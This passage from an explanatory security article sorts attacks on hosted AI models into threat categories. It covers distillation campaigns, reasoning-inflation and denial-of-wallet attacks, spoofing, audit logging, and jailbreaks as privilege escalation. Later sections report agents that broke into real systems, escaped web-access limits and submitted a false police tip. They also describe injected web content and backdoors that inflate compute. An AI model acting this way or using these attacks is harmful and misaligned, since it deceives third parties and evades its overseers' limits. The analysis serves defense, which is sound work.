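Neural networks are harder to extract. Different sets of weights can produce identical answers, for instance when two internal units are swapped, so queries cannot determine which set the owner has. Vassilev and colleagues report that even finding a network that behaves identically is computationally prohibitive in general. An attacker can still recover part of a network. A large language model's last layer takes a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers and produces a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, so an attacker who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and then the layer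 itself, up to a change of coordinates.

In 2024, researchers used this method to recover the last layer of some OpenAI models for under $20, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) notes that providers of major models have since removed the type of query the attack needed.

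### Copying language models through thousands of accounts

An attacker can acquire a language model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation "adversarial" when someone does it covertly, usually in breach of the developer's terms. The student may acquire the teacher's skills without its safety measures.

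In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 700 exchanges per account. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might have sent it, but variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

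By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories in China and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted that the February campaign would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, because Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. It described much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic later counted over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, so the prediction may not hold for the later campaign.

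Anthropic's tests suggest that the most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

### Do they belong in one category?

Siva Kumar and colleagues conclude that inversion, membership inference and model stealing all compromise confidentiality, but that none of them violates traditional rules on access. Both can be true because permission to query a model doesn't include permission to have its training data or parameters. STRIDE's definition of information disclosure depends on whether the person who obtains the information has a right to it, regardless of whether they read it or infer it, so inversion fits easily.

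Marshall and colleagues call membership inference a privacy issue and not a security issue because the attacker learns only that a record was included and doesn't see the training data. This argument is weak because inclusion in a study of patients with a rare disease reveals that a person has the disease. Membership would reveal almost nothing if the training data covered a country's whole population. Their example of predicting a patient's operation from age, gender and hospital doesn't support the argument, since it infers a hidden attribute rather than membership.

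Microsoft has since classed membership inference as a security vulnerability, but only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence. Attacks that do only moderately better than guessing, like those Hayes and Shumailov tested, might not qualify.

Model extraction is the hardest of the three to place, which may explain the question mark in Marshall and colleagues' entry for it. Extracting the logistic model is clearly information disclosure, because the attacker ends up with the owner's secret parameters. Distillation is less clear, because the student model has its own weights and the attacker trains it on answers that the provider chose to send. The provider mainly objects to how the attacker used those answers, which is closer to a license breach than a leak.

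The campaigns against Claude also involved more conventional threats. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the attackers used false identities, stolen payment cards and other customers' stolen keys, which is spoofing. Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered text that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, which is information disclosure by any definition. Claude's service returned a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, and the attackers saved it, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the original text. An analyst who recorded these campaigns only as "model extraction" could miss both the spoofing and the disclosure of the withheld text.

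Marshall and colleagues point out that an attacker can also run inversion on an extracted model, or use it to prepare evasion attacks offline, where the owner sees no suspicious queries.

### Why the usual defenses are not enough

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the service must decrypt the weights to use them, and the customer must be able to read the answer. Access control limits who can send queries, which reduces the number of possible attackers, but it does not stop a customer with a valid account.

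| Threat | Access control and encryption | Differential privacy | Query limits and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights | The main defense | No help | Little help, because the thief needs no queries |
| A user recovers a training record or its membership | Limit who can ask | Protects individual records | Slow down large searches, but one record may take few queries |
| A user infers a property of the whole dataset | Limit who can ask | Researchers report failures | Raise the cost |
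| A user copies the model's behavior | Limit who can ask | No guarantee | Raise the cost, most usefully when the copy needs many queries |

Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much one record can influence the model. Including the record can make any result at most *e^ε* times as likely, where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's effect on training and adding random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy.

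Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker's estimate can rise no higher than *e^ε* / (1 + *e^ε*), which is about 52% if *ε* is 0.1 and 73% if it is 1. Vassilev and colleagues note that practical systems often use much larger values, and that the 2020 US Census used 19.61. At that value the limit is above 99.9999%, so the formal guarantee means very little, although the actual leakage may be much smaller. They recommend measuring the actual leakage by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and trying to detect them.

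The guarantee also weakens when the same information appears in several records. With *k* copies, *ε* is effectively multiplied by *k*, which matters for a book copied across many websites. Differential privacy protects the training data but not the model, so an attacker could still use three queries to recover the weights of a logistic model trained with perfect privacy.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. They would not have protected the logistic model, and could hardly have protected BigML's without inconveniencing customers. Distillation needs many queries, but the attackers spread them over thousands of accounts, so per-account limits have to be combined with a way to recognize accounts that belong together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because the signal in one query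 may be weak but can accumulate over many. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detection is difficult because people use the same techniques for harmless purposes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, Anthropic now prevents new developer accounts from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, and uses a classifier that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. It also bans accounts, in some cases within two hours of an attack. These measures required some developers to change their software, and Anthropic said turning away distillers had cost it meaningful revenue.

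Attackers can also switch to a different model. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, had tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model but had given up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

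## Does denial of service mean something different for a model?

An attacker can make a model unavailable the same way as a website, by sending more traffic than the server can handle. But a few requests may be enough if each one makes the model do an unusual amount of work, and the victim may then lose money even if the service stays up. Some researchers also consider a model unavailable if it responds promptly but its answers are useless. An analyst who groups all of these under denial of service may choose a control that works against only one of them.

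### Flooding and rate limits

Most denial-of-service attacks use up the victim's bandwidth with connections or data. An inference service needs the same protection as any other server, mainly filters for hostile traffic and a limit on how many requests each caller can send.

A rate limit works well if requests take roughly the same amount of work. With 1,000 callers and a limit of 10 requests a minute each, the operator needs capacity for at most 10,000 requests a minute. But that number is a poor guide to the load if some requests take a hundred times as much work as others. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) warned that rate limits were not enough for this reason. It introduced the term "sponge examples" for inputs designed to maximize a model's energy use and delay.

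### Why some requests cost so much

A language model writes its output one token at a time and runs the network again for each token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as:

*cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)*

Here κ is the computation needed to process one token, and the reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. The operator can measure the input before accepting a request, but can measure what the model writes only as it is generated. The formula understates the computation needed for very long responses, because the model also relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

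Even the length of the input can be misleading, because inputs of the same length can produce different numbers of tokens. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that a typical model splits into 4 tokens. A single typing mistake raises that to 7, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens.

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues evolved sponge examples by keeping the inputs that took the most time or energy and recombining them. The best ones increased language models' energy use and delay by a factor of about 30. They also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, where 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some translations were thousands of characters long. The Azure experiments took around 200,000 queries, but random text also took a lot of time or energy to process on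 many of the models they ran on their own hardware, so an attacker might not need to search for sponge examples at all.

Image classifiers were much less vulnerable. They usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and then do nearly the same calculation on each, so sponge examples raised their energy use by only 1–3%. An analyst should therefore ask whether a model's workload can vary with its input. If it hardly varies, ordinary rate limits may be enough.

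### Making a model reason for too long

The computation reasoning models use varies more from input to input than it did for the translation models of 2020, and how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

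Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Letting the target model finish reasoning on every attempt would have been slow, so they trained a small network to predict from its internal state how long it would reason. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, which all now have successors. Prompts averaging 60 tokens produced an average of 17,096 tokens of output, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions.

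Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition averaged 11,926 tokens on the same models, so the attack used only about 43% more tokens than a hard question that a student might ask. This makes the attack difficult to block. A filter that checked for odd text and used another model to judge each prompt caught just 0.2% of the hostile puzzles.

Someone other than the user can carry out the attack. Kumar and colleagues hid unrelated problems in web pages that an application retrieves to answer a user's question. OpenAI's o1 model used 13,555 reasoning tokens instead of 751, about 18 times as many, and still answered correctly. That comparison used only five questions, but in larger tests on several models the increase reached a factor of 46. The user sees a normal answer, perhaps after a longer wait, and has no reason to report a problem.

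The attack could also begin during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it use more energy on every input. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor that lengthens a model's reasoning but leaves its answers correct. Both attacks use tampering to make the model slower or more expensive to run, as with the slowed model in the solar-farm case. An accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, so a team would also have to compare how much computation the model uses before and after a change.

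### Losing money instead of uptime

Who pays for the extra work depends on the contract. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee bears the cost. An application developer who pays for model access by the token gets a larger bill, even if the application's users pay nothing. Security researchers call an attack meant to run up this bill "denial of wallet", a term they first used for cloud services that charge by use.

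Agents are particularly exposed because they call a model many times during one task. Each call usually includes the results of the earlier tool calls, so the victim pays for the same text repeatedly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, describe the total input over *N* calls as:

*total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T*

*P* is the length of the initial prompt and *T* is the length of each tool result. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the agent makes 20 calls, and a malicious tool returns 2,000 tokens each time. The prompt accounts for 20,000 tokens and the tool results for 190 × 2,000 = 380,000. The tool sent only 38,000 tokens, so the victim paid for each token ten times on average. If the tool had returned 100 tokens each time, the total would have been 39,000 instead of 400,000.

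Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on six families of models and calculated the cost at the providers' listed prices. The most expensive session under attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. The victim pays for all the model calls, while sending the few hundred kilobytes of text needed for an attack costs the attacker a small fraction of a cent. But the attacker must first persuade the victim to connect to a malicious tool, or break into a tool the victim already uses.

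Zhang and colleagues report that total input in one attack session was 14,293 times the size of its first call, but input accumulates in any long session, so the attack does not account for all of that growth. When they reran tasks with different ways of handling the history, keeping the tool results in full raised the average cost of a session by 21–36%, with repeated input priced separately at the providers' rates for text they have already processed.

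Other attacks lengthen the chain of calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that a tool shows to an agent, so that the agent made many unnecessary calls before finishing its task. This raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) adds that misleading error messages can keep an agent looping without making progress.

It is debatable whether an attack that runs up the operator's bill is denial of service. Shostack's chart defines the threat as denying or degrading service to users, and users may notice nothing. A reviewer who asked only whether an attacker could take the system down might reasonably answer no and move on. The best reason to keep lost service and higher bills in the same category is that the operator's settings determine which one occurs. If an agent has a spending limit, the attack uses it up and the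 task stops; otherwise the task continues and the bill grows.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks, expanded "denial of service" into "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The new category includes denial of wallet, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The OWASP (2026) list, published in August, keeps the name, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks sixth of ten. The broader name suits the problem because it also covers accidents, such as a badly designed agent that repeats a failed step all night.

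### Is a useless answer a denial of service?

In a 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani count a model as available only if its outputs are useful, but they describe denial of service as exhausting the resources a service needs. A model ruined by indiscriminate poisoning may still have all the processors and memory it needs. The poisoning therefore makes the model unavailable by their definition without fitting their description of denial of service.

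Marshall and colleagues compare random misclassification of single inputs to temporary denial of service, presumably because the model works normally once the hostile inputs stop. Vassilev and colleagues instead define an attack on availability as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a service. Their definition covers poisoning that ruins a model's overall performance, but not evasion.

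Operators usually monitor whether a service is running and how fast it responds, and both measures can look normal when every answer is worthless. One of Marshall and colleagues' review questions is how a team would know if its outputs were wrong but caused no errors. Under the wider meaning of denial of service, this failure would count as an outage, which would encourage the team to monitor the quality of answers and have a replacement ready.

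Wrong answers can also deny service in the ordinary sense. In another of Microsoft's examples, trolls use certain words until a moderation system learns to ban those words, which locks out legitimate users whose names contain them. Similarly, if an attacker floods a security team with false alarms, the detector may become unusable.

The disadvantage is the overlap with tampering. Any wrong answer is less useful than a right one, so an analyst could put almost every attack on a model's accuracy in either category. Rate limits and extra capacity wouldn't correct the answers. Mauri and Damiani's threshold for availability, that outputs be clearly distinguishable from random noise, doesn't solve this problem. If an attack reduced a ten-class image classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, most businesses would switch it off, but it would still count as available because random guesses would be right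 only 10% of the time.

Vassilev and colleagues emphasize other users, which offers a better test. If an attacker submits a picture and gets the wrong label, everyone else can still use the classifier, so calling this denial of service adds nothing. If an attack makes the answers useless for users in general, they have lost the service, and the team should plan for an outage as well as look for the tampering that caused it.

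### Caps, budgets, timeouts and fallbacks

The simplest way to control compute-heavy requests is to cap the length of each response. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, with attackers' puzzles making up 10% of the traffic.

| Longest response allowed (tokens) | Share of computing time spent on hostile requests | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
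| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The percentages would differ on a large service that processes many requests together. Low caps reduce the damage, but they also cut off legitimate answers to difficult questions. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model may reach the cap while it is still reasoning, so the customer pays for an empty reply. A cap on each response also does little against an agent that makes hundreds of short calls.

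A budget for each caller covers all of that caller's requests, so it also limits long chains of calls. An attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. If the attack arrives through a web page or a tool, it uses up an innocent user's budget, and that user may be unable to finish a task. The budget still limits the operator's loss, but it turns a cost attack into an ordinary denial of service against the user.

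Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by releasing more money only when an agent made progress. Agents completed 22 of 24 test tasks under this rule, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. Shortening old tool results also worked better than deleting them. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents from two providers succeeded on 10 and 11 when the results were shortened, but on only 2 each when they were deleted. Few developers seem to use such controls. In a scan of 3,830 public code repositories for connecting tools to models, Zhang and colleagues found visible signs of any safeguard in 71.

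A timeout limits delay but not cost, since the victim may already have paid for the unfinished work. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy normal inputs take, using that to set a threshold, and returning an error when a request exceeds it. This works for a phone whose battery an attacker wants to drain. A self-driving car still needs to know what is in front of it after an error, so they recommend a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane and alerting the driver.

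An online service could fall back on a simpler model, but that model should not share the weakness that made the main model fail. Liu and colleagues' puzzles led the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to produce about 20,200 tokens, compared with about 3,900 for DeepSeek-V3 and 3,000 for Kimi K2, neither of which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Switching to a model without long reasoning would therefore limit token use, perhaps with worse answers to hard questions. If poisoned training data has made the main model's answers useless, a simpler model trained on the same data may be no better, and the team would need a version from before the poisoning.

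## What do spoofing and repudiation mean when a model answers or acts?

Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) and repudiation (denying an action) are harder to rule out when a model is involved. A customer who sends a question to a remote model cannot see which model answers it. An agent may act in a person's name without that person's knowledge. A team dealing with these threats has to establish who or what is acting and keep evidence that others will accept later.

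### Which model is answering?

The simplest case of spoofing is a false endpoint, an internet address that an attacker passes off as a trusted model service. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz limit spoofing to this case. The fake GPT-4 service in their example could pass every question to the real GPT-4 and return the real answer, so testing the answers would not expose it. The customer has to check the address instead. A web certificate shows who controls a domain, which is enough to detect a fake service if the customer knows which domain to expect.

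A certificate does not help if the address is genuine but the model behind it has been replaced. A provider might substitute a smaller model to save money, or an intruder might replace the model file. Mauri and Damiani list the replaced file under the trained model. Their table requires integrity but not authenticity there, so an analyst would record the replacement as tampering. For the customer it is also spoofing, because a different model is answering under the old name. Mauri and Damiani do require the deployed model to be authentic, but they assume its output can be verified and do not explain how.

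Model signing lets users check a model's files. The publisher hashes each part of the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Whoever loads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check should include the version number, since an attacker could otherwise install an old release that was signed before a flaw in it was known.

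Signing helps the person who loads the file, but a remote customer never sees the file and needs evidence about the provider's machine. Remote attestation can provide that evidence. The machine has a chip with a secret key built in by the chip's maker. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the model's weights. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the provider's published values.

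The encrypted connection must end inside the software that the chip has checked. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could use one machine to pass the attestation and another to answer the questions. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker. A poisoned model will still pass the attestation if its hash matches the published one.

Verifiable inference goes further by tying each answer to a model. In one version, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the machine that runs the model. But producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so the method is hard to use routinely with a large model.

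A customer who has a trusted copy of the model can also compare its answers with the provider's. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. If the customer asks 100 times and accepts the model when it answers "yes" more than 60 times, the result will be wrong about 2% of the time, whichever model is answering. The number of tries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if the substitute answered "yes" 68% of the time, the customer would need about 100 times as many. A provider that recognized the test could also defeat it by sending those questions to the genuine model.

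### Who is the agent acting for?

An agent often uses its user's password or access key. Each system then records the user as the actor, so nobody can later distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. If the company needs to stop the agent quickly, it may have to lock the user out as well.

It is better to give each agent its own identity. When the employee signs in and assigns a task, an identity service issues the agent a token, which is a short-lived, signed digital pass. The token lists the employee, the agent and the permitted actions, such as reading her calendar until five o'clock. The calendar system checks the signature and records both names. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, has separate fields for the person and the party acting for them.

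One agent can also pose as another. If agents exchange plain text, any of them can claim to be the finance agent, and the model reading the message cannot verify the claim. The software around the model should check a signature before passing the message on. It should also keep the agent's signing key where the model cannot read it, because a model may reveal anything it can read. A signature shows only which agent sent the message, so an attacker who has taken over the real finance agent can still send messages with valid signatures.

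These measures work between systems that have agreed to use them, but an agent on the open internet can pose as a person. The technology site Digital Trends reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 test runs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A password check does little against this kind of spoofing, because the agent that invents a persona also chooses its password.

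### Who is denying what?

In the classic repudiation threat, as Mauri and Damiani summarize it, a person deletes information about a transaction to deny that it took place, as when an attacker deletes the record of a login. Their machine learning version concerns the model's output instead, and requires that nobody can deny that the model generated it. The provider is the most likely to deny this, for instance after a chatbot has given a customer dangerous advice.

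This is very close to their definition of authenticity, that one can verify that the model generated the output, but the two differ in who must be convinced. Suppose a provider and a customer share a secret key, and the provider uses it to attach a code to each answer. The customer can check the code and be sure where the answer came from, but a court cannot, because the customer could have made the code herself with the same key. If the provider signs answers with a private key that nobody else has, the customer can prove their origin to anyone. Signing also protects the provider against forged conversations, as long as it signs every answer, so that a missing signature is suspicious.

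Mauri and Damiani's tables list 18 assets and require non-repudiation only for the deployed model. They would not prompt an analyst to ask who added a record to the training data or who approved a new version of the model. They also would not prompt the classic question of whether a user might deny giving an instruction, for example after telling an agent to sell her shares and seeing the price go up.

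Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz replace repudiation with "provenance loss", an even looser term. They justify it by the need to trace outputs to data sources, but their example is someone switching off the inference logs. These problems differ because an inference log can show which prompt led to a harmful answer, but not which training documents did. Provenance can also be lost without anyone wanting to deny anything, for example if a disk fills up. The broad term is useful for finding gaps in a team's records, but an analyst should still ask who would benefit from each gap.

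### What a record needs

Whichever definition a team adopts, it needs much the same records. Microsoft's 2026 advice asks for logs of prompts and context, clear attribution of actions, and audit trails. For an agent, a fuller list would be:

| Item | What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The account, key and session behind the request, and the time | To link requests from one source, although a stolen key will point to its owner |
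| Full context | Standing instructions, conversation, memory and retrieved documents | A web page may have changed since the model read it |
| Model and configuration version | A hash of the weights, the settings, the filters and the available tools | A provider may update a model without renaming it |
| Output | The exact text or other result | The model may not produce it again |
| Tool calls | What the agent sent to each tool and what came back | To establish what happened outside the model |
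| Approvals | Who approved an action, when, and what they saw on the screen | The person may have seen only a misleading summary |
| Authority | Whose permission the agent was using, with its limits and expiry | To separate the agent's actions from the user's own |

Tool calls need their own log entries because a model may describe its actions wrongly. In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's test, a hostile email led a chatbot to say it had made the sender an administrator and to print what looked like a database of users and passwords. An investigator who had only this reply could not tell whether any account had changed, although Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe the model as executing the attacker's commands.

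### A log that reveals deletions

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent opens the invoice, a manager approves the payment, and the agent sends the money. The invoice turns out to be fraudulent, so the manager deletes the record of her approval and denies giving it. A hash chain would reveal the deletion, because each record's hash depends on the previous record's hash.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash. A toy version with two digits is easier to follow. Let a number *m* stand for the contents of each record, start with a previous hash of 0, and calculate:

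*new hash = the last two digits of (7 × previous hash + m)*

| Record | Contents | m | Previous hash | Calculation | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks the agent to pay | 12 | 0 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The agent opens the invoice | 45 | 12 | 84 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | The manager approves the payment | 30 | 29 | 203 + 30 = 233 | 33 |
| 4 | The agent sends the money | 58 | 33 | 231 + 58 = 289 | 89 |

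After the manager deletes record 3, record 4 still lists 33 as the previous hash, but the record before it now has the hash 29. She could hide the mismatch by recalculating record 4. Since 7 × 29 + 58 = 261, its new hash would be 61, and the shortened chain would look valid.

To prevent this, the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone the manager cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor has 89 on file, a log that ends in 61 is clearly false. The auditor's copy also exposes deletions at the end of the log. If someone deleted only record 4, the other three would still form a valid chain, but it would end in 33 instead of 89. The manager could easily invent a false record that led back to 89 when the hash has only two digits, but this is infeasible with SHA-256.

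The chain can show that nobody has altered the log since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entries were true or complete in the first place. If the software recorded an approval that the manager never gave, the chain would preserve the error. If the agent made a second payment without recording it, the chain would show no gap. An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to detect either problem, such as an approval that the manager signs with her own key, or a bank statement to compare with the recorded payments.

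### Why rerunning the model may not help

An investigator with an incomplete log might try to reproduce the output by giving the model the same input. This often fails because language models usually choose each token at random, according to calculated probabilities, so a reply with a 5% chance appears in only about one run in 20. For this reason, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran each of their 50 test prompts three times.

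A developer can remove this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token, but outputs may still vary because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101. A server handles several requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the later text depends on that choice.

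Rerunning an agent is harder, because web pages change and a second run might repeat a payment. A faithful replay needs saved tool results, the same weights and software, the same random numbers and often the same type of chip. An auditor who reruns a sample of requests to detect a swapped model also has to allow for differences in software, random numbers and chips.

A model's written reasoning also belongs in the log, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted. The reasoning is another output, and it may include a reason that had no effect on the action or omit one that did. A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the action changes.

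Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests by the same partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In that case at least, the model does not seem to have needed confidence that the targets were simulated to attack them.

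### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of less serious incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

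One of the forms was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted a message at 11:27 p.m. on July 18 in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene of a killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

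The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of the murder. This is an unusual kind of spoofing because Claude did not impersonate any particular person. The police could hardly require proof of identity from everyone, since they would probably lose some genuine tips. Anthropic was better placed to prevent the spoofing, for example by making the agent stop before submitting any form. A label identifying the sender as test software would also have helped the police recognize the message.

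Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about it until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police department calls the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

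Nobody denied anything, so this was not repudiation in the classic sense, but the records provided the evidence that non-repudiation is meant to guarantee. Anthropic could establish which model had acted, quote its instructions and the text of the form, and identify and shut down the automated process responsible. The police could confirm that the tip had reached no investigator. But the police did not know who had written the message, and Anthropic had not noticed that its own records showed this. Most of the delay came before the discovery, so more detailed records would have shortened it only if a person or program had examined them sooner.

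The volume of records makes this difficult. For its review of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, including one of an incident from January 2026. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Claude can review its own transcripts at this scale, but it may share the blind spots of the model it is reviewing.

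Monitoring during a test can allow an earlier response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the police tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites. In October, Anthropic turned off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

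### Privacy and the law

Full records contain whatever people typed, which may include medical questions, passwords and business plans. A log that protects against repudiation is therefore a new target for information disclosure. European data protection law also requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. In many cases they must erase it at a person's request, but erasing a record from a hash chain would look like tampering.

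A company can reduce the conflict by storing the text separately. The chain then contains only a hash of the text combined with a secret random number that differs for each record. If the hash covered only the text, someone could guess a short text, such as a diagnosis, by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. When the company deletes the text and the random number, the chain stays valid, but an investigator can then see only that a record existed, not what it contained.

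The European Union's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Under Articles 19 and 26, both providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

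The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

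Even then, the Act will not require everything in the table above. Article 12 does not require complete prompts, tool results or protection against deletion, and an office agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic found the January 2026 incident in August, by which time a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

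## Do jailbreaks and prompt injection count as elevation of privilege?

Elevation of privilege means gaining abilities without permission. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot obtains text that its developer told it not to write, and someone who hides instructions in an email may get an assistant to act on them. Researchers have classed these attacks as elevation of privilege, tampering and misuse of a confused deputy. The right category depends mainly on what the attacker can then do that an access rule should have prevented. An injection that lets an outsider use somebody else's authority is usually elevation of privilege, while a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text usually isn't.

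### A refusal as a kind of permission

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify jailbreaks as elevation of privilege because the attacker gets past the model's safety guardrails. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue for this more fully in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They concede that a language model has no user accounts or root access in the usual sense. They instead define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or the application's standing instructions tell it to withhold. A jailbreak removes the model's refusal to use those abilities.

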